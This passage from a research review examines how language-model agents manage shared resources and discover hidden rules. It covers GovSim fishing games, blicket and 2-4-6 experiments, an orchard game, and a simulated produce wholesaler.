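Borah compares models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. Yuan and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and changed what it had to consider before acting. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in February 2026, with its long-form reasoning switched off. The agents could see everyone's earlier harvests but couldn't talk, and they did not receive the sentence that tells each agent the safe catch. Each method played 50 games in each of GovSim's settings:

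| What the agent considers before acting | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most useful action now (ReAct) | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| The option that stands out (Focal) | 36.8% | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| The others' intentions (ProAgent) | 29.2% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| The others' next actions (Classic ToM) | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Hypotheses about the others' strategies (HypMinds) | 80.7% | 35.8% | 23.0% |
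| Whether its choice rests on an arbitrary convention (CFD) | 84.2% | 49.7% | 43.7% |
| How the group should divide the work (Theory of Scene) | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

These percentages are the share of the 12 months that the resource lasted, not the share of runs in which it survived. A score of 8.3% means the resource collapsed in the first month of every run. With the simplest method, ReAct, the lake lasted 5.6 months on average and the river only 1.4. So a recent model can still fail at the original task without long reasoning or a chance to talk.

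In the first month, agents using ReAct calculated that they could take half of the resource and still let it grow back fully. That would be right for a sole owner, but they ignored the other four agents, so it was five times too much for each to take. Agents using Classic ToM (theory of mind) did consider the others, but expected them to take a lot and drew the harmful conclusion that they should harvest before the others did.

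Reasoning about other agents sometimes helped. At the lake, Classic ToM did better than ReAct, and HypMinds did better still, but ProAgent did worse than ReAct in every setting. How the agents used their predictions about others mattered more than how much they reasoned about them.

Theory of Scene, Yuan and colleagues' own method, has each agent ask whether the group is drawing on the same resource and, if so, how to share it. The agents can all reach the same answer without predicting each other. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because its instructions tell agents to divide a resource when one agent's use leaves less for the others. Yuan and colleagues left out the sentence stating the safe catch because it would give the agents the reasoning they were supposed to produce. The Theory of Scene instructions also give the agents part of that reasoning, though they don't state the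 safe catch.

### Groups in which foresight favours defection

With 100 agents, predicting each one individually becomes impractical. HypMinds tried to name 92 of the other 99, and Yuan and colleagues had to discard 48% of its decisions because the answers were too long or unreadable. Willis and colleagues avoid this by asking a model for a strategy only once. The model describes the strategy in words and then turns it into a program, which plays all 20 rounds. The program can respond to how many players cooperated in the previous round, but not to individuals.

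Researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies that put either the group or the player first, and collected 9,216 in total. They then simulated users who could see each other's earnings and choice of model and attitude. Users tended to copy those who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low.

The rules of their common-pool game explain why. Each player either harvests with restraint or takes twice as much. If everyone else always shows restraint, a player in a group of four who always takes double earns only about 15% more over 20 rounds than it would with restraint, because the stock shrinks considerably. In a group of 64, it earns 97% more, and the others lose only about 1.5% each. Better foresight would make a player in the larger group more confident that taking double is worth it.

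The study ran the models at low reasoning effort, so it doesn't show what strategies they would write if they reasoned more. But a selfish player in a large group has nothing to gain from forecasting the damage more accurately, because other people bear almost all of it.

### Paying to punish, and helping for free

A public-goods game has no resource to preserve, so the only future effect to predict is how the other players will respond. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, each player has one unit and can keep it or contribute it. The contributions double, and every player gets an equal share. In a group of four, each player gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A player who free-rides, keeping its unit while the other three contribute, gets 2.5.

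Players can discourage free-riding by punishing it, but punishment usually costs the punisher something. Suppose a player can pay 0.2 to take 0.6 from a free-rider, reducing the free-rider's payoff from 2.5 to 1.9, which is less than the 2 it would have earned by contributing. If the free-rider contributes in the next round, each of the other players gets 2 instead of 1.5, so the punisher more than recovers its 0.2. But each contributor would prefer someone else to pay. To punish willingly, a player needs to look at least one round ahead and believe that the free-rider will change.

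*Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), tested a public-goods game in which models could choose whether to take part in such punishment. Reasoning models opted out and free-rode more often than conventional ones. According to Borah's summary, this lowered both group and individual earnings. If so, we can't describe the reasoning models simply as clever and selfish, because a selfish player with good foresight would have tried to avoid lowering its own earnings.

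*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies a setting in which agents give up nothing by helping each other. Some capable models still withheld help, which neither impatience nor a mistaken forecast of a depleted resource can explain. The researchers analysed 8,807 of the agents' private thoughts to find out why, but they caution that the reasons an agent states may be rationalisations. The same caution applies to Borah's explanations of the collapses, which rely on what the agents wrote before they acted.

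### Which failures does more reasoning remove?

Arithmetic errors are the clearest example of a failure that more reasoning might fix. In the 2024 side tests, Llama-3-70B usually failed to predict next month's fish stock or to choose a sustainable catch. In Borah's versions of these tests, the later Llama-3.3-70B was nearly perfect at both. The tests differ, and Llama-3.3-70B isn't a reasoning model. But its agents did have to reason in writing, and they seemed able to do the necessary calculations.

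The Llama agents still didn't recalculate the safe limit when the pool shrank. Under a king, three peasants took $15 each, their fair share of a full pool. The king then took $60, the safe amount for the whole group, and left $15. The next month, the pool held $30 and the group could safely take $15, but the peasants took $9 each because that seemed moderate. Their $27 total exceeded the limit before the king took anything. A careful reasoner would avoid this by recalculating the limit each month.

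A model also has to harvest safely every month. When Yuan and colleagues extended GovSim to 120 months, agents using Theory of Scene usually took almost exactly half the resource. Then, in a single month, they divided up all of it instead of the safe half. Half of the runs had ended by month 12 at the pasture and by month 28 at the river. If the risk is the same every month, a run has about a 6% chance of ending each month at the pasture and 2.4% at the river. Even at 2.4%, only about one run in twenty would last 120 months. More reasoning could make such mistakes rarer, but a single one can still end a run because the resource can't recover.

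Reasoning is much less dependable when agents must predict what others will do. It helped GPT-5's workers take less to allow for a greedy boss, but it led o4-mini's peasants to a convincing argument for emptying the pool. More careful reasoning could correct that argument. If a king really will take everything, however, more reasoning won't save the pool, because the agent is right to take as much as it can.

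In a later account, the GovSim group still attributes the failures at the lake to limited reasoning, but accepts that better reasoning does not always bring cooperation. It may even make cooperation less likely in a large group of selfish players, or in a last round that everyone expects, because the players no longer make the mistakes that kept them from defecting.

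## Can models discover an unknown rule by experiment, and does that save the resource?

In GovSim, the agents' prompts included the rule for how fish reproduce. Without that rule, the agents would have had to propose one and run tests that could prove it wrong. Psychologists have long studied both abilities with small puzzles about machines and numbers, and researchers now give the same puzzles to language models. Nobody gains by solving such a puzzle badly, so self-interest can't explain a failure there, though it might explain overfishing in GovSim.

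### Which objects switch on the machine?

In the blicket task, a machine lights up when certain objects are on it. Psychologists call these objects "blickets", a made-up word. The player has to find out which objects are blickets and how many of them the machine needs. Under an "any one" rule, a single blicket is enough. Under an "all together" rule, the machine lights up only when every blicket is on it. Extra objects make no difference under either rule.

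Suppose there are four objects, A to D, and the player knows that exactly two are blickets. Six pairs and two rules make twelve possibilities. The table shows how many would remain after each first test:

| Objects on the machine | Left if it lights up | Left if it stays dark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 |
| A and B | 6 | 6 |
| A, B and C | 9 | 3 |
| All four | 12 | (never happens) |

Putting all four objects on the machine is useless because it lights up in all twelve possible cases. Putting A and B on it eliminates half the cases whether or not it lights up. Researchers measure how much a test narrows the possibilities as information gain, which here is log₂(cases before ÷ cases after), in bits. Testing A and B together gains 1 bit. Testing A alone gains 2 bits if the machine lights up and about 0.4 if it stays dark. It stays dark in nine of the twelve cases, so the average gain is 0.81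 bits.

Suppose the machine lights up with A and B on it. Adding C would be a wasted test, because the machine would light up under all six remaining possibilities. Removing B is a much better test. If the machine stays dark with A alone, and then with B alone, the only possibility left is that A and B are the blickets and the machine needs both.

After the first test, five of the six remaining possibilities are "any one" rules, so guessing "any one" would be sensible. Guessing this way becomes a bias if the player keeps the guess after evidence rules it out, or doesn't look for evidence that could.

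*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a text game, and language models showed both problems. Each game had four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The agent could move one object per step for up to 32 steps, then had to say which objects were blickets. Models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the all-together rule than under the any-one rule. The all-together rule isn't inherently harder, because a program that always chose the test with the highest expected information gain solved every game and needed about the same number of steps under either rule.

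GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models records of tests they hadn't chosen themselves, which separates choosing good tests from drawing the right conclusion. Under the all-together rule, every model did better with the ideal program's record than with one produced by GPT-4o, the best explorer among the models, so poor testing was part of the problem. But even though the ideal program's record left only one possibility, only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score with it. When that model chose its own tests, however, it sometimes learned less than an agent that moved objects at random.

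The researchers reduced the preference for any-one rules without retraining by having the model list different hypotheses, treat them all as equally likely, and choose tests to eliminate as many as possible. This suggests the models could represent the all-together rule but rarely gave it enough weight to test it.

Human adults have the same preference, while four-year-olds readily infer an all-together rule when the evidence points to one. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the adults' bias from text adults wrote. That is plausible, but models don't generally copy human errors. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 models with people on judgements about an effect with two possible causes, and finds that most models don't make the typical human mistakes.

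### Are people better experimenters?

Earlier studies of adults had mostly shown them a fixed set of tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let 102 adults choose their own, with four objects of which two were blickets, and gave six models the same task. The table shows how often each found both the right objects and the right rule. There were 51 adults per rule, and each model played 24 games per rule:

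| | All together | Any one |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek chat | 4% | 46% |

Every model still did better with the any-one rule, but GPT-5 beat the average adult on both. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers on all-together rules, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5's exact score should also be treated with some caution, because its 24 games per rule were six arrangements repeated four times each. The setting used makes a model's answers nearly identical from run to run, so these games give less information than 24 separate ones would.

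GPT-5 also needed no more tests than people did. In the all-together games that they solved, GPT-5 used 10.4 tests on average and adults used 11.2. If the player doesn't know how many blickets there are, four objects allow 32 combinations of blickets and rule. Five tests would be enough to identify the right combination if each test ruled out half of those remaining, though no strategy can always do that. Both GPT-5 and the adults therefore used about twice as many tests as an ideal experimenter might.

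Another 204 adults did not run their own tests. Half only watched someone else's tests, and the other half proposed tests but saw the results of another person's instead. Under the all-together rule, 69% of the people who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who proposed tests but saw someone else's results. A fisher at a shared lake has some of the same difficulty if it can't see what the others caught.

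More recent results suggest that the basic task has become easy for strong models. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the standard version in every run, under both rules. But the prompt described both rules, so the model only had to decide which one applied.

### Tests that can only confirm

A player has no such list of rules in the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. The player proposes other triples, hears whether each one fits, and tries to work out the rule.

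Most people first guess a rule like "each number is two more than the last". They might test it with 8, 10, 12 and hear that these numbers fit. But the actual rule is "any three numbers in increasing order", so every triple that matches their guess will fit. A more informative test is 1, 2, 10, which breaks the guessed rule. If it fits the actual rule, the guess is wrong, and if it doesn't, the player can eliminate "increasing order".

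Of Wason's 29 participants, six got the rule right on their first attempt. These six had made 1.79 tests that contradicted their guess for every test that matched it, compared with 0.24 among those whose first answer was wrong.

A test that matches the player's guess can still prove the guess wrong, so choosing one isn't always a sign of confirmation bias, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. Suppose the hidden rule is "even numbers that go up by two". A player who guesses "goes up by two" and tests 3, 5, 7 will be told no and learn that the guess is wrong. Matching tests are useless mainly when the true rule is broader than the guess, as it is in Wason's puzzle.

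Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a larger version of the task with many hidden rules, most of them broad. On each of 45 turns, a model stated its current guess and tested one triple. A run counted as a success if the model stated the correct rule at any point, even if it later dropped it. The researchers ran each of eleven model settings 80 times, and tested three of the models both with and without long-form reasoning.

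They also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a property of the last triple and propose one that is opposite in that respect. "Dual goal" asks for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, so that a triple outside the first rule counts as a discovery about the second. The table gives the success rate for some of the models, with the number of contradicting tests per matching test in brackets:

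| Model | Plain instructions | Think in opposites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) |

Under plain instructions, every model tested more triples that matched its guess than triples that contradicted it, and models with a higher ratio of contradicting to matching tests tended to succeed more often. This correlation is hard to interpret because the researchers stopped counting a run's tests once the model had stated the right rule. A model stuck on a wrong guess may keep testing triples that match it until turn 45, so failure could cause a low ratio as well as result from one.

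The instructions are better evidence that one-sided testing causes failure, because they changed how the models tested. Jhaveri and colleagues report that prompting raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but their table shows that this average covers only the six reasoning settings. In the other five, the instruction to think in opposites raised success from 19% to 25%, and the dual-goal instruction lowered it to 13%. Some gains also had little to do with confirmation bias. QwQ-32B solved more puzzles with its ratio almost unchanged, and GPT-4o solved more while its ratio fell.

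More reasoning did not remove the bias either. With long-form reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved more puzzles but made far fewer contradicting tests, down from one for every two matching tests to one for every seven. Its guesses must have improved enough to make up for the worse tests. A model could get much better at reasoning about the lake and still fish in a way that never reveals its mistake.

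Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen models on transcripts written under the think-in-opposites instruction. The trained models solved more number puzzles without the instruction, and they improved at a version of the blicket task that they had not trained on. On that task, the training helped less than putting the instruction in an untrained model's prompt.

### When the rule changes without warning

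A well-tested rule may stop working if conditions change. For example, a safe catch would no longer be safe if a disease slowed the fish's reproduction. Alderete and colleagues, most of whom work for Amigo AI, added this kind of change to the blicket task. With five objects, the machine at first needed A and B together to activate. After a few successes, the rule changed without warning, and in the hardest version the machine then needed C, D and E together.

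Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in three setups. The first agent received only the task description. The second also had a four-phase plan: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, and verify. The third had the plan and a set of monitors run by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the recent history and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly it suggested, for example, that a reliable rule had stopped working. If that score reached 6, the software told the agent that "the causal rule appears to have changed" and added a phase for investigating the change.

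Each agent played 50 games:

| Outcome | Bare agent | With plan | With plan and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the rule changed (counted as right) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Never lit the machine again after the change (wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Lit it again and found the new rule | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Lit it again but answered wrongly | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Right overall | 70% | 68% | 90% |

The plan helped agents work out the new rule once they had lit the machine again, raising their success rate from 73% to 94%. But it also led them to test long enough to trigger the change and then, in 14 games, to answer with the old rule. Overall, the plan made no difference until the researchers added the monitors.

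Alderete and colleagues describe those 14 games as a trap in which the agent had no evidence that anything had changed. That doesn't quite fit with the monitors preventing such games, since a monitor can detect that a rule has stopped working only after it has failed at least once. The researchers sorted the games by how often the machine had lit up, so an agent that saw A and B fail but still gave its old answer would also count as trapped, even though it had evidence and failed to revise its belief.

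The bare agent's mistakes resemble those in the 2-4-6 task. In all eight games it got wrong after lighting the machine again, it answered that all five objects were blickets. Five objects light up the machine under the new rule, so the agent had found a set that worked but had not removed objects to see which were necessary.

The monitors gave the agent the crucial hypothesis. The researchers wrote them by hand, included "the rule has changed" among the possibilities, and refined them over many rounds of the same experiment. They also chose the categories in the table after seeing early results. When the machine instead lit up only 70% of the time with the right objects on it, all three agents scored between 73% and 77%. When the order of the objects mattered, the bare agent succeeded in 20% of games and the agent with monitors in 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. The monitors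 covered both of these surprises, so an agent may need more than the right hypothesis to solve the problem.

### An orchard with hidden payoffs

In all these puzzles, a test takes one turn, its result appears at once and nobody else interferes. An experiment on a shared resource can use up part of the resource, while other users change it at the same time. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put groups of agents, run by some of the strongest models available, in this situation.

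Five agents share an orchard on a grid with six patches of apple trees, each in one of five colours. Every apple starts unripe, becomes ripe, then over-ripe, and finally rots. An agent eats an apple by walking onto it. For each colour, eating the apple at one stage earns a full point and eating it at any other stage earns less, but the agents are not told which stage is best. The stage at which an apple is eaten also affects how quickly its tree bears fruit again. The software can combine point values and growth speeds into about 60 million sets of rules.

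A tree whose apple has been eaten grows another only if there are still apples nearby, and it regrows much faster when there are several than when there are one or two. A patch that has been picked bare therefore stays bare. A tree whose apple has rotted recovers by itself, so a patch that everybody left alone would last indefinitely. As with the fish, the next harvest comes from what the agents leave.

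The agents play five trials of up to 400 steps each. Between trials, the software restores the orchard with the same layout and hidden rules. The agents can't talk to each other. The software records what each agent has learned about payoffs and regrowth, and each agent also writes notes, which it condenses into a short list of lessons between trials.

Guo and colleagues tested eight models, each in teams of five copies, with three different orchards per model. The table shows how much of the payoffs an average agent had discovered by the end, and what the agents did with that knowledge:

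| Model | Payoffs known | Apples eaten at their best stage | Points per apple | Points per agent per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |
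| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |

All the models, even the tiny Qwen3.5-4B, discovered a similar share of the payoffs. They differed much more in how they used what they discovered. DeepSeek's agents discovered as much as Claude's but ate only about half as large a share of their apples at the best stage.

No team kept the orchard alive for a whole trial. Teams of every model except Claude Opus 5.5 stripped it early in every trial and did no better with experience. Claude's teams made it last much longer.

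The software restores the orchard after step 400, so even a perfectly cooperative team should eat everything in the last few steps. The teams got less than they could have because they stripped it early, while there was still time for many apples to grow back.

Claude also owes most of its lead to eating apples at the right stage rather than to restraint. Dividing each model's points by its points per apple gives about 16 apples eaten per agent per trial for Claude, and 13 or 14 for the others. The two effects can't be separated completely, because an agent that waits for an apple to reach its best stage also leaves it hanging, where it helps nearby apples grow.

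### Did the agents misunderstand the orchard?

The models did not need to discover the most important rule, because every prompt explains that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial and that trees recover much faster with several apples around them. Only the payoffs and the differences in growth speed are hidden. The study therefore mainly tests whether models can learn what each apple is worth, rather than how the resource sustains itself.

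An agent can still fail to apply a rule it has been told. Guo and colleagues print the full prompt that one GPT-6-Sol agent received at step 40 of its first trial. At step 25, the agent had written that it should "avoid clearing the patch while testing over-ripe fruit, since hanging apples support regrowth". At step 34, it ate an over-ripe cyan apple and learned that these pay half a point. It ate another one step later, which taught it nothing new about the payoff. By step 39, it had seen only one apple left on the six trees it knew of in that patch.

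The agent evidently understood how the patch worked. Its first over-ripe apple was a reasonable experiment, though it did the group considerable harm. Because the agents can't share what they learn, each of the five has to eat its own sample of every colour and stage. The second apple is easier to explain as an attempt to get half a point before another agent took it.

The notes from Claude Opus 5.5 show more of the reasoning. After the first trial, one agent wrote that it and a neighbour had eaten the cyan patch bare by step 64, and that the patch stayed dead for the rest of the trial. The agent traced the loss partly to its own actions and wrote a sensible rule to prevent another, "Never take the last 3 of a patch". Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial.

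Then they started to fail sooner again. From the third trial on, nearly all of Claude's agents concluded that holding back was pointless because the others would strip the patches anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The rivals were copies of Claude Opus 5.5, though the prompt doesn't mention this. Each copy expected the others to take the apples and so took them itself, which made the others' expectation more accurate.

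A selfish agent in this position would be right to take the apples. Guo and colleagues checked this with teams of five GPT-6-Luna agents, telling some to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. A selfish agent earned more than a cooperative one no matter how many of the other four cared about the group. The normal prompt also encourages selfishness, since it includes the line "Only the points YOU earn count for you".

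The same experiment provides the best evidence on whether misunderstanding explains the failures. Five agents told to care about the group earned more each than five told to care only about themselves. Both teams used the same model and had the same information about the orchard, and no agent knew what the others had been told to care about. If GPT-6-Luna's selfish teams had failed simply because the model couldn't understand how apples grow, adding a sentence about caring for others should not have helped. Each mix of agents was run only three times, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

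Agents' notes may leave out the real reasons for what they did, as with the written explanations in Borah's study. But the notes here fit both the changes in how long Claude's orchards lasted and what happened when Claude had different neighbours. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues put one agent from each of five models in the same orchard. Claude still chose apples at their most valuable stage but no longer left any to regrow. It wrote that "Apples held back mostly go to others", and its score fell to its neighbours' level. The mixed team emptied the orchard about as fast as teams without Claude.

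Claude could defend the patches in one way, by firing a beam that sends a neighbour back to its starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. Claude's agent fired it at the neighbour that was stripping the most, but noted that zapping it once or twice had not stopped it.

### A river that one agent can clean

Guo and colleagues also ran a game in which cooperation means doing work. Apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough. To clean it, an agent picks up two basic tools in a particular order and fires at the waste. Seven of the 16 possible pairs have an effect, and the agents have to find them by experiment.

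The models were good at discovering the rule by experiment. In the first trial, GPT-6-Sol's agents spent 30% of their steps exploring, and the team ate its first apple at step 145. In later trials, they spent 3% of their steps exploring and ate the first apple at step 74 on average. Claude's teams improved from step 157 to step 47. Individual agents never learned every useful pair, but they didn't have to, because they could divide the work.

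The agents also learned that they could leave the cleaning to others. After its second trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent reported, "I ate 39 apples without firing or entering the river", and planned to rely on the others to clean. A teammate had cleared 49 cells of the river and eaten nothing. In later trials, teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less.

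This looks partly like a mistake about cause and effect. One GPT-6-Sol agent noted that it had eaten 12 apples in the first trial and 44 in the second, when it harvested while others cleaned. But the whole team was still learning to use the tools in the first trial, so the comparison can't show that the agent ate more because it avoided the river. An agent sees its own apples but only some of its neighbours' work, so it can easily credit the harvesting and overlook the cleaning.

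In the mixed group, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river even after noticing that one neighbour never did. It earned much less than it had among copies of itself, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most, but the apples kept growing. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

The same model gave up on the orchard, where an agent can achieve less alone. An agent that cleans the river alone still gets some apples that would not have grown otherwise, and Guo and colleagues found that a lone cooperator earns more than it would in a team where nobody cares about the group. At the orchard, a lone agent that leaves an apple hanging only gives a neighbour the chance to eat it. Claude made opposite choices in the two games, as we'd expect from an agent that had worked out the likely effects of its actions in both.

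### What the orchard experiment leaves open

Small differences between the models mean little, because each model had only three orchards and the models ran at different reasoning settings. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran with reasoning off because it otherwise produced excessively long chains, GLM-5.3-Flash ran at low effort, and Claude and Qwen3.8-27B ran at medium. The finding that no team kept its orchard alive is much more reliable, because it held for all eight models.

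It is less clear how much of the damage was deliberate. Agents have to find their way around using an 11-by-11 window of a map drawn in letters, and a neighbour can eat an apple before they reach it. Models other than Claude ate between 38% and 55% of their apples before the most valuable stage. They may have been racing their neighbours or planning badly. We could tell these explanations apart if each model had also played in the same orchard alone, as people did in Moxnes's fishing experiments.

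A test of whether agents can discover how a resource sustains itself would also have to hide the growth rule. An agent might then have to strip a patch to learn that bare patches never recover, much as the fishers had to overfish a little to learn how the stock grows. Sacrificing one patch out of six would be a small loss for a team that could share the result.

These teams had no group chat like GovSim's where they could propose a limit. After the first trial, Claude's agent had a reasonable limit, "Never take the last 3 of a patch", but it could only write this in its own notes, which its four copies would never read.

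## Do agents notice delayed harm from their own decisions and act on it?

An agent that runs a business alone has no neighbours to distrust, so it can't have made a harmful decision to get in ahead of a rival, as Claude's agents did at the orchard. If its decisions lose money weeks later, it may not have noticed the loss, may not have traced it to its own decisions, or may have understood the cause and still changed nothing. Several research groups have built simulated businesses that help to tell these failures apart.

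### When the records leave out the damage

Suppose a shop could sell 100 kg of potatoes over a 16-hour day, but its buyer stocks only 80 kg. If customers arrive evenly, the potatoes run out after 12.8 hours. The sales record shows 80 kg and leaves out the customers who came later. A buyer who forecasts from past sales will stock 80 kg again and sell all of it, so the forecast will look perfect. If the buyer then cuts the order to 76 kg to avoid waste, the shop will sell all 76 kg, and that forecast will look perfect too.

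Statisticians call such records censored because they can't show demand above the available stock. The buyer is like a fisher who thinks the lake always refills and never tests this with a large enough catch. The buyer could estimate demand by stocking 110 kg for a day and seeing how much is left over, or by scaling up the sales to account for the hours the shelf was empty: 80 × 16/12.8 = 100 kg.

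It's even harder to find out why a regular customer is leaving. Suppose a restaurant orders 100 kg a week, keeps receiving only 90, and gradually cuts its orders to 33 kg. The supplier can fill the smaller orders in full, so by the time the loss is large, the recent records list only complete deliveries to a customer who seems to have lost interest for no reason. To find the cause, the supplier has to look back several weeks, to when the deliveries fell short.

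### Ninety days of buying produce

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built both problems into a simulation called SMB Bench. An agent buys produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers that order regularly.

Each morning at 5 a.m., the software starts a new conversation with the model. The agent sees a summary of the business and can read its earlier notes, search the sales records, compare suppliers' offers and place orders. It can also switch on "shortfall cover" for a regular customer. If the wholesaler then runs short, the software buys the missing produce at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Cover can easily lose money on the order itself, so it pays off mainly by keeping the customer's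 later orders. Without cover, the agent owes the customer only 5% of the value of the missing goods, so going without looks cheaper.

The researchers ran six businesses in three versions each:

- In normal quarters, missed deliveries have no effect on later orders.
- In customer-loss quarters, they do. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, a customer's orders are down by two-thirds.
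- In supplier-shock quarters, customers react in the same way, and from Day 21 the cheapest supplier also delivers late and cancels more often.

The agent sees the same things on the first day in all three, so it has to learn from experience whether its customers react. The researchers can then compare how the same model runs the same business with and without delayed harm. The score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter. The score includes a deduction for customers whose orders have shrunk, so an agent can't raise it by neglecting customers in the final weeks.

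Sixteen models played each of the 18 tasks three times, which produced 859 scored runs after five technical failures. For comparison, Bansal and colleagues programmed three buyers that use no language model. The fixed buying rule estimates demand from the last 14 days, corrects for empty shelves, and orders enough to last until the next delivery plus a day and a half. It keeps no notes and never changes its approach. A scripted expert follows wholesalers' usual practices, and a solver plans with perfect knowledge of the future. The table gives the average profit per quarter for these buyers and some of the models, with the customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters combined as "changed":

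| Buyer | Normal | Changed | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with perfect foresight | | | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | | | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $907 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 |
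| Grok 4.7 | $5,711 | −$9,939 | −$4,722 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | −$8,667 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule on average, by $863 to $1,337, and none did so in every run. The rule is a sensible routine that involves no foresight, like that of the fisher who takes 10 tons out of habit and looks far-sighted as long as the lake is full.

Both models did worse relative to the rule in the changed quarters, when customers reacted to missed deliveries. Claude Opus 5.5 finished only $650 behind the rule in normal quarters but more than $7,900 behind it in changed ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned about $16,000 less in changed quarters than in normal ones, while the rule earned about $5,500 less. The models' buying decisions evidently did limited damage when customers tolerated missed deliveries, but much more when customers reacted to them.

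### Good notes, small orders

Bansal and colleagues looked more closely at 485 runs by nine of the models. All nine bought 5% to 42% less produce by weight than the fixed rule did, and runs with smaller purchases tended to earn less.

The agents often ordered far less than they themselves expected to sell, so poor forecasts don't fully explain this. The researchers found 136 cases in which an agent had written down a numerical forecast of a product's demand, and in 107 of them (79%) the agent then stocked less than 60% of that forecast. A careful buyer might stock a little below the forecast to avoid wasting food, but a gap of more than 40% is hard to justify as caution.

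In one run, broccoli had sold out seven days in a row. GPT-6 Astra noticed and wrote that it would "test a modest increase in its forecast". But it kept ordering much less than the suppliers were offering, and broccoli sold out on nine of the next ten days.

The researchers tested whether the agents were right to ignore their own notes. The simulator can restore any morning of a finished run exactly and replay the rest with different orders. The researchers picked 50 cases in which a product had been out of stock for at least a quarter of the week's opening hours and GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that more of it was needed. The agents had raised their orders in only 8 of the 50. The researchers then replayed these cases with the orders that the notes called for.

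The value of the business at the end of the quarter rose by between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales. That is a large gain in a simulation where a reference buyer makes a profit of about 3% of sales. Because the replay changes only the orders, it is much stronger evidence than the correlation between buying less and earning less. It shows that these agents had usable advice in their notes and lost money by not following it. But it covers only two models and only advice to buy more stock, so it doesn't show how good the agents' notes are in general.

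### Customers who order less

An agent can see an empty shelf in the same day's records, but it may take weeks to see that a customer is leaving, and the agent then has to work out that its own missed deliveries were the cause. Customers reacted to missed deliveries in 323 scored quarters across the nine models. In 69 of these (21.4%), the agent wrote at some point that the falling orders were linked to its own shortfalls. In 12 of the 323 (3.7%), it also switched on cover for all six customers within three days of writing this.

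Some agents noticed the harm but blamed the wrong cause. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 saw on Day 33 that orders were shrinking and attributed this to outside demand. On Day 71, more than five weeks later, it recorded that orders had collapsed after its own missed deliveries, and it switched on cover the same day.

Other agents waited for proof while the damage went on. Grok 4.7 found no sign in eight days of records that shortfalls reduced later orders, and decided that "local cover will remain off until demand destruction is observed". Leaving cover off did no harm in the normal version of that business. In the customer-loss version, customers without cover ended up ordering 11% to 20% of what they would have ordered with full deliveries. On the last day, Grok's notes still listed customers' sensitivity to shortfalls as unverified.

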